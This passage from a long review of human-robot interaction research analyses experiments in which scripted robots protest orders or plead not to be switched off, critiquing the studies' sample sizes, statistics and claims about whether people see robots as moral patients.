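Most participants who heard the robot protest reported some discomfort, but those who knocked down the tower were not significantly more comfortable than those who spared it. Women in Experiment 2 reported more discomfort than men, yet Briggs and Scheutz reported no matching difference in who spared the tower. One participant in the earlier experiments admitted being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected, so at least one person noticed the effect on their feelings, and noticing it may have helped people resist.

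This comparison is flawed because the two groups were rating different experiences. Everyone who insisted had sat through the whole protest, including the sobbing and the slow walk to the tower, while someone who relented at the first refusal had heard one mild sentence. A sensitive person who stopped early because of discomfort could therefore report the same discomfort as a tougher person who went on to the end. The researchers called their measure of comfort "rather crude", and it cannot rule out that discomfort matters.

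Briggs and Scheutz concluded that ascribed agency was not a strong influence in this task. In Experiment 2, the answers of people who insisted and people who relented had differed only on the questions about remote control, and in Experiment 3 they did not differ on those either. When the two experiments were combined, the difference in perceived autonomy between the groups was no longer significant. People in Experiment 3 also thought the robot more autonomous overall than people in Experiment 2 did, but they spared the tower no more often. Briggs and Scheutz did not claim that agency never matters, since other researchers had found people more reluctant to destroy or switch off robots that behaved intelligently.

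The comparison between experiments is weaker evidence than it looks because two things changed at once. The robot in Experiment 3 seemed more autonomous, but it was also no longer pleading to save its own work. If the first change made people more willing to spare the tower and the second made them less willing, the effects could have cancelled out.

Asked about the result in *Getting Robots to Say No* (Mirsky, 2016), Briggs gave another reason why a real influence might not show up. People who see a mere machine may give up because they think it cannot comply, and people who see an agent may insist because they regard it as a subordinate. Both reactions are the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Combined with the reactions of people who relent out of concern for the robot, they could leave no overall relationship between agency and behaviour. This explanation is after the fact and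 doesn't fit Experiment 2 especially well, where the people who insisted were those who saw a remote-controlled machine. But it does show that different reactions can cancel out in an average.

### Small samples and the wrong question

The conclusion of no strong support is fair, but the data could hardly have supported any other. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *Have I Got the Power?* that a researcher needs 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between them (half a standard deviation). Experiment 2 compared five people with eight. By the same standard, groups of that size can reliably reveal only a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, which is enormous for a psychological questionnaire. A moderate link between perceived mind and relenting would probably have gone unnoticed.

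Small samples also cast doubt on the one difference that did appear. Bartlett and colleagues explain that a significant effect in an underpowered study tends to be exaggerated, because only a large difference can reach significance. Briggs and Scheutz also tested many questions, which raises the chance that one will come out significant by luck, and they reported no correction for this. The autonomy gap in Experiment 2 may be real, but it could easily be much smaller than three points.

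A larger study with the same questionnaire would still not have tested the patiency hypothesis, because how autonomous a robot seems is a poor guide to whether people believe it is distressed. A low autonomy rating is a somewhat better guide, since anyone who thought a person was producing the sobs had a good reason to dismiss them. But no published item measured whether participants thought the robot could suffer, minded losing the tower, or would be wronged by being made to destroy it. The comfort question came closest, but people may feel uncomfortable for many reasons, such as suspecting that an experimenter is watching.

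These experiments neither confirm the patiency hypothesis nor provide much evidence against it. Briggs and colleagues went well beyond the 2014 paper's findings when they wrote in 2015 that their laboratory's earlier work had "supported experimentally" the importance of seeing the robot as a moral patient.

### Did people insist because they saw a puppet, or see a puppet because they had insisted?

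Participants rated the robot only after deciding what to do with the tower. Their decisions might therefore have caused the autonomy gap in Experiment 2, with people who had insisted playing down the robot's mind to justify themselves.

Other experiments besides the one with beef jerky give evidence that people play down minds in this way. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed 959 meat eaters pictures of a cow and a lamb. They described one animal as bound for slaughter and the other as moving to a new paddock, and swapped these roles between participants. People credited the animal bound for slaughter with less capacity for things like pain, fear and joy. The experiment repeated one from *Don't mind meat?* (2012) by Bastian and colleagues. *Don't mind meat?* also found that people denied minds to animals more when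 they expected to eat meat straight away, which is closer to the tower task because it involves the participant's own conduct.

However, the effect was small. Jacobs and colleagues estimated it at about 0.3 standard deviations, whereas the published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 1.5 standard deviations in Experiment 2. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but self-justification would have to be far stronger towards robots than towards cattle to explain the whole gap in Experiment 2.

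Harming a robot may also not lower people's view of its mind. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, found that people attributed more capacity for pain to a robot after seeing someone harm it, although harm also had opposite effects. These people only watched the harm, so they had nothing to excuse. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds to robots*, had people watch a video of a robot and found that those who reported more mental conflict attributed more mind to it. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people worked alongside a robot in a simulated emergency. In that experiment, more conflict was associated with attributing less intention to computers, perhaps because the robot's limitations were so obvious.

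A simpler explanation than self-justification is that only the participants who insisted saw the robot give in. It refused three times, begged and sobbed, and then obeyed the fourth order. That looks like a machine following a script, or an operator with no prepared objections left. To participants who relented, the robot appeared to have stood firm. The two groups could therefore have started with the same view of the robot and ended with different ones. The gap in perceived cooperation is even easier to explain, because the robot refused some people more often than others.

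None of these readings fits Experiment 3 well. Participants who insisted in that experiment also forced a sobbing robot to comply and saw it give in, yet they did not rate it less autonomous than the others. Briggs and Scheutz suggest that this is because everyone in that experiment already thought the robot fairly autonomous. It is just as possible that the gap in Experiment 2 arose by chance.

In the tower task, a convenient time to measure perceptions beforehand is when the experimenter returns with the headset, after the robot's proud introduction. At that point participants have not yet done anything they might want to justify, and they have not seen the robot give in.

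### How much was at stake

Participants lost almost nothing by sparing the tower, since the briefing only encouraged them to topple more than one. Briggs and Scheutz describe relenting as a decision in which people weigh how serious the alleged wrong is, what they stand to gain or lose, and what they owe to the others involved. They thought participants probably saw little downside to upsetting the robot, but that someone who expected to work with it again might see more. They also proposed making success depend on toppling all three towers, to see whether people cared more about the task or about not upsetting the robot.

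This matters for the patiency hypothesis because very slight concern is enough to change a decision when there is no reason to decide otherwise. A participant who thought there was a one-in-a-hundred chance that the robot minded could reasonably have left the tower alone, and so could one who merely found the scene unpleasant. Half of the participants knocked it down anyway, which suggests that many of them had no such concern or that the briefing sheet influenced them more than the researchers supposed.

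Pressure from an experimenter can apparently override people's concern for a robot. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* describes a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which every participant followed instructions to give a robot learner stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to the maximum voltage. In the tower task, the experimenter was out of the room, and nobody told hesitating participants to go on.

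## Changing the robot's body and its way of speaking

In the first three tower experiments, the robot was a Nao that pleaded aloud, so people might have hesitated because of its humanlike body or because of its voice. Researchers at the Tufts laboratory tested these possibilities separately. In 2014 they compared the Nao with a robot that looks nothing like a person, and in 2015 they had the Nao protest in writing. Neither change significantly affected how many people spared the red tower.

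### A humanoid and a robot on wheels

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) gave 13 participants a Nao and 14 a modified iRobot Create, a low disc on wheels built on the Roomba vacuum cleaner's base. Both robots protested aloud, but only the Nao could kneel or put its head in its hands. Nine of the 13 people with the Nao had it knock down the red tower, as did 11 of the 14 with the Create. Agency ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots, or between the people who insisted and those who relented.

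In *Overselling*, Briggs took this as evidence that a robot's behaviour can matter more than its looks. He argued that looks only set people's expectations, and that a robot then gives strong evidence of intelligence by holding a conversation. That is plausible, but both robots talked, so the study could not measure how much the talking mattered. The first tower experiment is more useful here because the robot's body was the same in both groups. Participants rated the robot's comprehension almost twice as high when it protested, although that rating does not show that they thought it could suffer.

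Comparing the Nao with the Create tests the patiency hypothesis only if participants thought the Nao was more able to suffer, and nobody asked them whether they did. The role account predicts that changing the body would make little difference either way, because both robots had the same job.

### What the robot was "supposed to" do

Participants who made the robot knock down the red tower did differ from those who relented on one question, whether the robot was "supposed to" knock it down. The average rating was 7.7 among those who insisted and 3.9 among those who relented (p = .0008). Judging from the published test statistic, only about 20 of the 27 participants' answers were included in this comparison. Even so, the difference was roughly two standard deviations, and it would remain significant after a standard correction for testing sixty questions. The difference in perceived autonomy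 in Experiment 2 would not remain significant after a correction for even two questions.

This is the best evidence for the role account in any of the tower experiments. Briggs and colleagues also asked participants what they understood by "supposed to". In reply to one such question, 15 of the 27 described an obligation that came with the task, and six described the robot's purpose. One participant wrote that robots "should default to my commands", whatever the robots' personal feelings. Someone who thinks this way can believe that a robot has feelings and still insist, so perceived patiency alone would not make them back down.

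However, participants answered after the task, so what they had done and seen could have influenced both these answers and the autonomy ratings. Someone who had seen only refusals could conclude that the robot's programmers meant it to refuse, which is another ordinary meaning of "supposed to".

The role account and the patiency hypothesis can also overlap. A participant may decide that the robot should not have to destroy its own work because they feel sorry for it. One participant explained "supposed to" by saying that "the robot felt morally conflicted by my command", which attributes feelings to the robot.

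### Why people spared the tower

The questionnaire also asked people why they had left a tower standing. Six of the seven who spared the red tower answered, and five of them mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease. One "felt too guilty having it knock down the red tower", and another held back because the order "caused the robot distress".

Taken at face value, the second answer expresses a belief that the robot was distressed, which is what the patiency hypothesis requires. Guilt is weaker evidence, since people can feel guilty about upsetting something they don't think can be upset. The main problem is that only people who had left a tower standing were asked the question. Those who insisted may have felt just as guilty, and in the earlier experiments they reported about as much discomfort as those who relented.

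The sixth person "doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower" and had given the robot low agency ratings. This participant had given up on a machine that seemed unable to comply. One such person can noticeably lower the average agency rating in a group of seven, which may help explain why those who relented did not rate the robot's agency higher than the others did.

Briggs and colleagues concluded that participants' reasons for relenting or insisting varied. The researchers had deliberately left the social situation vague, and their instructions didn't indicate how to respond to a protest. Participants therefore had to rely on their own ideas about what a robot owes the person in charge.

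### A written protest

In the 2015 study *When Robots Object*, Briggs and colleagues tested whether people had been responding to the robot's voice. They recruited 53 students and discarded data from 11 because of technical faults, leaving 21 in each group. One group heard the Nao speak. The other read the same words on a laptop, which beeped at each new message. The written version replaced the sobbing with a crying emoticon, but the robot still knelt and lowered its head into its hands.

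Eight of the 21 people who heard the protest spared the red tower, compared with 11 of the 21 who read it. The difference is not significant (p = .54). Briggs and colleagues alternated the two versions from day to day instead of randomising individuals, so other differences between days could have affected the result.

A more expressive voice might have produced a larger difference. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to think a human composed a script when they hear someone speak it than when they read it, but not when the voice lacks natural variation in pace and intonation. The Nao spoke through text-to-speech software, which the researchers had slowed slightly to lower the pitch and make the speech clearer.

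Oddly, Briggs and colleagues concluded that speech is probably slightly more effective than text, although their own counts point the other way. They based this on a Bayesian estimate of the toppling rate after speech minus the rate after text. The most likely values were below zero, which would mean that fewer people toppled the tower after a spoken protest. But 62% toppled it after speech and 48% after text, so the estimate should have been above zero. Perhaps they entered the data as towers spared instead of towers toppled, which would reverse the sign. The rest of the paper supports the counts for the written group, since it gives 11 as the number of people eligible to explain why they had spared the tower. (For the spoken group it gives nine, where the counts give eight.)

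After meeting some resistance, 29 of the 42 participants sent the robot to a different tower. Thirteen of these later came back and had it knock down the red one. Some of them may have considered the objection and overruled it, though others may only have wanted to finish the easy towers first. Briggs and colleagues thought that switching did not predict the outcome, because the 29 split almost evenly. It is more useful to compare the 29 with the people who never switched. By subtraction, only three of those 13 spared the red tower, compared with 16 of the 29 who switched. With so few people, this only hints that those who switched were more open to the objection.

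### Distress and reluctance as reasons

The written protest changed the reasons people gave more clearly than it changed their behaviour. In the spoken group, six people explained why they had spared the tower; four cited the robot's emotional display and two its reluctance. In the written group, all 11 people who spared the tower explained why; ten cited the robot's reluctance and one its crying posture. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p of about .03), but it rests on 17 answers.

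This result does not fit the patiency hypothesis well. When the robot did not sob audibly, people hardly mentioned emotion, but they spared the tower at least as often. If the first group had spared it because the robot sounded hurt, fewer people in the second group should have done so.

Mentions of reluctance are consistent with three explanations. Some participants may well have been crediting the robot with a wish, which fits the patiency hypothesis because overriding a wish is arguably a way of wronging someone. "Reluctance" could also describe a robot that has given a good reason, which fits the justification account, or a machine that will evidently never do as it is told, which fits apparent inability. Briggs and colleagues reported only the broad category, not which of these participants meant.

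### A refusal without a reason

Briggs and colleagues reasoned that if written protest stopped nobody, the voice must have been what stopped people, and the justification account would be wrong. Written protest did stop people, so the result did not rule out the account. But both groups received the same justification, so comparing them cannot show whether it made any difference. The kneeling or the refusal itself could have produced the same result.

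None of the tower experiments included a robot that refused without giving a reason, so nobody knows how many people would have spared the tower if the robot had only said "No".

Every protesting robot also showed some distress. Briggs and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have had a major influence, because the Create could not express distress with its body and the Nao in the written group could not express it aloud. But the Create could still express distress aloud and the Nao could still show it with its body, and the researchers accepted that someone should test a robot that can do neither.

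A better experiment would have four groups, in which the robot refuses with or without a reason and with or without distress. If people respond to reasons, they should heed a calm robot much more often when it gives one.

### How uncertain the comparisons are

Combining all the groups that were due to face a protest gives a better estimate of how often people relent.

| Study | Robot and protest | Participants | Spared the red tower |
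|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Nao, spoken | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Experiment 2 | Nao, spoken | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Experiment 3 | Nao, spoken, about another robot's tower | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| 2014 appearance study | Nao, spoken | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| 2014 appearance study | Create, spoken | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| 2015 speech and text study | Nao, spoken | 21 | 8 (38%) |
| 2015 speech and text study | Nao, written | 21 | 11 (52%) |
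| All protest groups | | 106 | 45 (42%) |

Without the one person in Experiment 2 who never reached the protest, the combined figure is 44 of 105, still about 42%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 52%, so the robot's protest stops a sizeable minority of people in this task, and perhaps half.

The comparison between bodies is far less certain. With the Nao, 4 of 13 people spared the tower (30.8%), and with the Create, 3 of 14 did (21.4%), a difference of 9.3 percentage points. To find the margin of error, multiply each group's proportion of sparers by its proportion of topplers, divide by the number of people in the group, add the two results and take the square root:

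√(0.308 × 0.692 / 13 + 0.214 × 0.786 / 14) ≈ 0.169

The standard error is about 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 33 points, on either side of the difference, so it runs from about −24 to +42. A humanlike body might therefore make people much more likely to spare the tower or a good deal less likely. The upper end is as large as the apparent effect of protesting at all, since 42% of people spared the tower when the robot protested and nobody did when it didn't.

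The table gives a rough idea of how much results can vary by chance in groups this small. In four of the groups, a Nao pleaded aloud for its own tower, and the proportion of people who spared it ranged from 31% to 62%. That 31-point range is more than three times the gap between the Nao and the Create.

The appearance study's p-value of .45 is not evidence that there is no difference. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed, calculated on the assumption that there is no real difference, so it cannot be used to prove that assumption. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that about half of scientific papers nevertheless treat a non-significant result as showing no effect.

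Researchers can test directly whether any difference is too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend setting a limit in advance for how large a difference would still be negligible, then checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls within it. If the limit for the gap between the Nao and the Create were 10 percentage points, the study would fail the test, because its 90% interval runs from about −18 to +37. It would pass only if the limit were at least 37 points or so. To have a good chance of passing with a limit of 10 points, an experiment would need about 420 people in each group, even if the two bodies had exactly the same effect.

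The comparison of speech and text has the same problem. The 95% interval for written protests relative to spoken ones runs from 16 points less sparing to 44 points more.

A Bayes factor measures how strongly the counts favour one hypothesis over another. For the two bodies, the counts are about 2.2 times as likely if the body makes no difference as they are if each group's true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. For speech and text, the Bayes factor is about 1.8. Halsey cites a recommendation to treat a factor of 3 as moderate evidence, so both results only weakly favour "no difference".

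### A larger study of robot bodies

A larger experiment did find that a robot's body affects how people feel about its treatment. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 201 people each watched one of three videos of humans abusing a robot. Viewers reported more anger at the abuse of a two-legged robot (4.19 on average) or a humanoid (4.12) than of a spider-like machine (3.04). Reported guilt was also highest for the two-legged robot and lowest for the spider. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same participants, found that viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid were also more willing than viewers of the spider to accept the robot in their video as a buddy.

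The videos differed in more than the robots' bodies, though. In one, a person tore off the spider's legs one by one. In the other two, people laughed at the robots while kicking and pushing them, and several viewers called this bullying. Some of the extra anger may have been a reaction to the bullies, and one viewer wondered whether a person who would bully a machine would also bully a child. None of the robots protested, the viewers had not given the robots any order that they could withdraw, and the questionnaire did not measure whether viewers thought the robot could suffer.

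The results still give some idea of how large a difference the appearance study could have missed. The humanoid and the spider differed in anger by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the Nao and the Create had differed that much in perceived agency, a study with 27 participants would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

### The claim of experimental support

Briggs and colleagues wrote in 2015 that earlier work had "supported experimentally" the patiency hypothesis. They were referring to two papers from 2014, the full report of the first three tower experiments and the appearance study, but neither paper reported such support.

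In the appearance study, Briggs and colleagues described their hypothesis about agency as "unsupported". They asked what else could explain people's behaviour, if not their views on the robot's "agency and patiency". They ended by discussing whether people would take robots seriously as moral *agents*, which is a different question from whether people see them as moral patients.

The closest thing to support is the gap in perceived autonomy in Experiment 2. Briggs and Scheutz described it in 2012 as consistent with their agency hypothesis, "though in a subtle way", but it did not hold up once they added Experiment 3. The other possible support comes from the five people in the appearance study who mentioned distress or unease, at least one of whom seems to have seen the robot as something that could be hurt. But all five had relented, and there are no explanations from people who insisted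 to compare with theirs. Their explanations are a reason to test the patiency hypothesis, not the experimental support that the 2015 paper claimed.

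## Robots that plead not to be switched off, hurt or shut away

In the tower experiments, the robot mostly objected to losing its work. A robot can also object to its own treatment, for example by saying it is afraid of being switched off. The patiency hypothesis should predict people's responses best in these cases, because a robot's fear is a reason to leave it on only if the robot can be afraid.

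### A robot afraid of the dark

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao, the humanoid robot from the tower experiments. A hidden operator chose its scripted lines. Participants planned a week of activities with the robot and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants, the Nao was sociable. It joked, talked about its birthday and said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it was functional and only confirmed that it had recorded each answer.

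The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The Nao responded to 43 of the participants, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again. It stayed silent with the other 42.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 13 to 42). This is stronger evidence that a protest changes behaviour than any single tower experiment provides. The number of people who left the robot on did not differ significantly between those whose earlier conversation had been sociable and those whose conversation had been functional.

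As in the tower experiments, participants lost almost nothing by sparing the robot. However, not everyone understood they had a choice. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether the announcement had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5). The average rating was 2.9, and answers varied widely. Some of the 30 people who switched off a pleading robot may have thought they were following an instruction.

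The 14 people who left the robot on gave 22 reasons between them. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour. One man wrote that "as a good human" you do not want to make "anything or anyone" experience fear. He seems to have believed that the robot could be afraid, or at least that it was wrong to take the risk. A woman left it on because it "said he does not want to be switched off", attributing a wish to the robot.

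These answers fit the patiency hypothesis better than anything participants said in the tower experiments, but they come only from people who left the robot on. Horstmann and colleagues also asked the people who switched it off why they had done so and what they had felt, but did not publish those answers. Some of those people may have felt just as sorry for the robot.

### How long people hesitated

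Among the people who switched the robot off, those who had heard the plea waited 10.0 seconds on average before first trying, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who had not. The timing started after the robot finished speaking, so the length of the plea does not explain the difference.

Horstmann and colleagues found that a robot's plea delayed people more in switching it off after a less sociable conversation than after one in which the robot had talked about its likes and experiences, although they had expected the reverse.

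| Earlier conversation | Average hesitation without a plea | Average hesitation after a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people hesitated longest when a robot that had seemed like a machine made an emotional outburst because the outburst clashed with their impression of the robot and they needed time to make sense of it. If so, the longest hesitation reflected puzzlement more than concern. The researchers also found that the plea delayed only people who were fairly positive about robots or keen on technology. They thought the enthusiasts might have been waiting to see what the robot would do next.

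The 14.4-second average is not very reliable. The published averages imply that it comes from only 14 people. Their standard deviation was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average, so a few very slow participants probably account for much of the average. The timings also leave out everyone who refused to switch the robot off, who were presumably among the most reluctant.

Participants liked the robot more after a sociable conversation, and those who liked it more reported more stress after the decision. However, how much they liked it did not explain how long they hesitated. Horstmann and colleagues concluded that hesitation depended on how autonomous the robot seemed once it objected.

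That conclusion is a guess, because the researchers did not measure perceived autonomy. They used the standard Godspeed questionnaires to collect ratings of how humanlike, alive and intelligent the robot seemed, but left those ratings out of the analysis. Later researchers have nevertheless cited the study as though the analysis had included them. For example, Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, summarise the study as showing that participants attributed more humanlike traits to a robot that protested.

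### What a reanalysis could test

Horstmann and colleagues published their complete data set, so other researchers could check whether the plea made the robot seem more alive. They could also check whether, among the 43 people who heard the plea, those who left the robot on rated it as more alive than those who switched it off. These groups had only 13 and 30 people, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation or more, and a null result would be weak evidence that the ratings didn't differ.

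Participants rated the robot on a computer between the two tasks, before anyone had mentioned switching it off. If the file includes ratings of aliveness from that point, what participants did later cannot have affected those ratings. The main weakness of the ratings in the tower experiments was that participants' behaviour could have affected them.

Two other questions in the file may be more useful. People rated their scruples about switching the robot off on a scale from 1 to 101, and the average was 39, with a very wide spread. If many of those who switched off a pleading robot reported strong scruples, concern for the robot was common but often not enough to change what people did. People also reported whether the announcement sounded like a request or a free choice. If those who left the robot on had mainly heard it as a free choice, the experimenter's authority probably mattered even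 in this mild form.

None of this would test the patiency hypothesis directly, because people can think something is alive, such as a houseplant, without thinking it can suffer.

### Shutting down without a plea

Oberlender and Erel studied how people react when a robot makes no verbal objection. They asked 40 students to sort screws by size while an industrial robot arm leaned towards the screws and nodded, as if it were following the work. A researcher then asked each student to press the arm's power switch to keep it from overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

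Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with three of the 20 who saw it fold. Most of the second group said the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its resting place. One student called the collapse "tragic", and another thought the arm looked helpless.

People can evidently find a shutdown upsetting even when the robot is factory equipment and makes no plea. But these students reacted to something that happened after they had pressed the switch, so their reactions could not have influenced the decision to press it. In the study by Horstmann and colleagues, all but one of the people whose robot made no plea switched it off. Perhaps concern stops people only if something prompts it before they act, as a plea does.

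Talk of dying may also be just a figure of speech, since people say that phones and batteries die. The students who saw the arm collapse rated it less alive than the others did (2.7 compared with 3.1 out of 5). That would be odd if they believed they had watched a living thing die, although they may have been rating the limp arm in front of them.

### When someone gives the order

Switching off the robot was officially optional in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, but in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) told participants to do it. Each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with an iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable, catlike face. Participants had read in their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

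When the experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch off the iCat, the robot begged to stay on. Participants had to turn a dial to switch it off. The robot's speech slowed as they turned the dial and sped up if they turned it back. All 38 people whose data the researchers analysed switched the robot off.

The experimenter was in another room, and nobody urged participants to continue after the initial order. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* wrongly reported that a scientist who was watching had forced them to "kill" the robots.

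The iCat had been either helpful or useless at the game, and either polite or pushy. People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the helpful, polite version and 11.8 seconds for the useless, pushy one. Bartneck and colleagues inferred that intelligent, agreeable robots seem more alive. But they also used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed, so they could not use it to show that people hesitate because a robot seems alive. People may have listened longer to a robot that had been pleasant company. Every iCat begged, so the experiment cannot show what difference the begging made. The groups were also small, with eight people in one and 11 in the other.

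Participants' remarks while they hesitated are more informative. In WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013), Bartneck recalls that people started to argue with the robot, telling it that they were sorry "but it has to be done", and then still did not do it. Someone who answers an objection and apologises for overruling it is treating it much as they would a person's. That looks like heeding, though it could also be the habit that the social-response account describes. Either way, participants justified themselves to the robot by saying they had to do it, and nothing the robot said changed that justification.

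If the true rate of refusal had been 30%, as in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, the chance of no refusals among 38 people would have been about one in a million. A Hungarian experiment casts doubt on the obvious explanation, which is that an order discourages refusal more than an invitation does. *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, a thesis on the psychology of human-robot interaction, reports that an instructor told participants to switch off a Nao after a task. The robot then said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. A third of the participants left it on, about the same proportion as when switching off was optional. Even the group that decided fastest took eight seconds on average.

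An order alone therefore does not make everyone ignore a plea. The iCat's players also knew from the start that they would have to switch it off, which gave them time to get used to the idea, whereas Horstmann and colleagues deliberately gave people the choice without warning. The samples may also have differed in their attitudes towards robots. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) found in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* that people with more positive attitudes were more likely to grant such a request.

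### Electric shocks and a hammer

An experimenter can apply more pressure by staying in the room, as in *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues, 2005), a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram's participants believed that they were giving a man electric shocks for his mistakes in a memory test. Bartneck and colleagues replaced the man with a robot and told participants that its new learning algorithm was sensitive to electricity. After each mistake the robot made, participants had to raise the voltage by 15 volts and shock it again.

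The robot shook its arms, begged participants to stop, complained that the shocks were hurting it and refused to go on. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times. All 20 participants went on to the maximum of 450 volts, though the researchers noted that participants showed compassion for the robot.

Articles about robots usually compare this with a figure of 40% or about 65% for Milgram's human victim. Each figure is correct for a different version of his experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that 16 of 40 participants (40%) gave the maximum shock when the victim sat in the same room. When he was in the next room, 25 of 40 (62.5%) did so if they could hear him cry out, and 26 of 40 (65%) if he did not. The robot sat on the table in front of the participants, so 40% is the right comparison.

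In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), 25 students spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. The experimenter then gave them a hammer and told them to kill it, saying that it had not become intelligent enough and might otherwise pass on its "genes". All 25 students obeyed. The robot could not object, but some students protested on its behalf. One said, "The robot is innocent", and another called the task inhumane.

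Students hit a robot an average of 3.4 times if it followed the light well and 9.6 times if it followed it badly. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) speculated that people held back because the better robot seemed "sort of alive". They also considered that it might have looked more expensive, or that some people struck one hard blow to spare it any suffering. Those people would have seen the robot as a moral patient and destroyed it anyway. Because of a camera fault, the researchers also lost their data on how long people hesitated and how often the experimenter had to press them, which would have been easier to interpret than the number of blows.

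### Did authority override concern, or was there little to override?

The participants who shocked the robot may have cared about it but obeyed the experimenter anyway, or they may have cared so little that the experimenter hardly needed to insist.

Milgram's other results show how much authority can matter when the victim stays the same. When participants could hear the man in the next room and the experimenter was present, 25 of 40 gave the maximum shock. When the experimenter left and told them to carry on alone, 9 of 40 did. When participants chose the voltage themselves, only one of 40 did. They presumably thought the man could feel pain in all three versions, so obedience is a poor measure of whether people see a victim as a moral patient.

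People who obey may also be trying to help the victim. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, had 40 students give shocks to a virtual man when he answered incorrectly. These students put more stress on the correct answer, apparently as a hint, than students who read out the same words with no virtual man present. Only six quit. The compassion that Bartneck and colleagues noticed may therefore have been real.

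But authority cannot explain the whole difference between the robot and the man. Milgram's experimenter also urged people on, yet 60% of those in the same room as the man stopped before the maximum shock, while nobody stopped for the robot. The simplest explanation is that people were less concerned about the robot, though Dutch students and university staff in 2005 may have differed from Americans in the early 1960s in many other ways.

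Believing that the victim was in pain seems to have mattered in Milgram's experiments too. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. If the patiency hypothesis is right, the same should happen when the victim is a robot. But participants described their beliefs only afterwards, so some may have claimed doubts to excuse what they had done.

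A reanalysis described in Scientific American found that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and concluded that disbelief does not explain why they obeyed. Both findings can be true, because believing in the man's pain may have made people somewhat more likely to stop, while many who believed in it carried on. Seeing a victim as a moral patient is therefore not enough to make people comply with his objection, even when the victim is human.

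It may not be necessary either. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, asked people to shock a virtual character they knew was not real. *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* reports that six of the 23 who could see and hear the character withdrew before giving all the shocks. They can hardly have believed that it was in pain, so the social-response account explains their behaviour better. Another 11 people communicated with the character only by text after a curtain came down, and none of them withdrew. This suggests that sight and sound trigger the response, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance (p of about .15).

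None of the robot experiments repeats the version of Milgram's study in which participants chose the voltage. If people left alone with a pleading robot stopped at a low voltage, the experimenter's authority must have overridden real concern in the 2005 study, but if they carried on, the participants in that study probably felt little concern. Horstmann and colleagues' experiment comes closest, since nobody pressed participants to switch the robot off, and 70% of those who heard the plea still did. But switching a robot off is much milder than giving it painful shocks, and people may do it without thinking it harms the robot.

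### A robot shut in a closet

Someone who only watches a robot being mistreated has less reason to justify it afterwards than someone who gave the order. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. It showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then an adult interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more.

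Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The adult replied, "You're just a robot. It doesn't matter to you." Robovie insisted that it did matter, that the remark hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The adult put it in the closet anyway. The children had therefore heard the adult and the robot argue about whether Robovie was a moral patient. An interviewer then questioned each child for 50 minutes.

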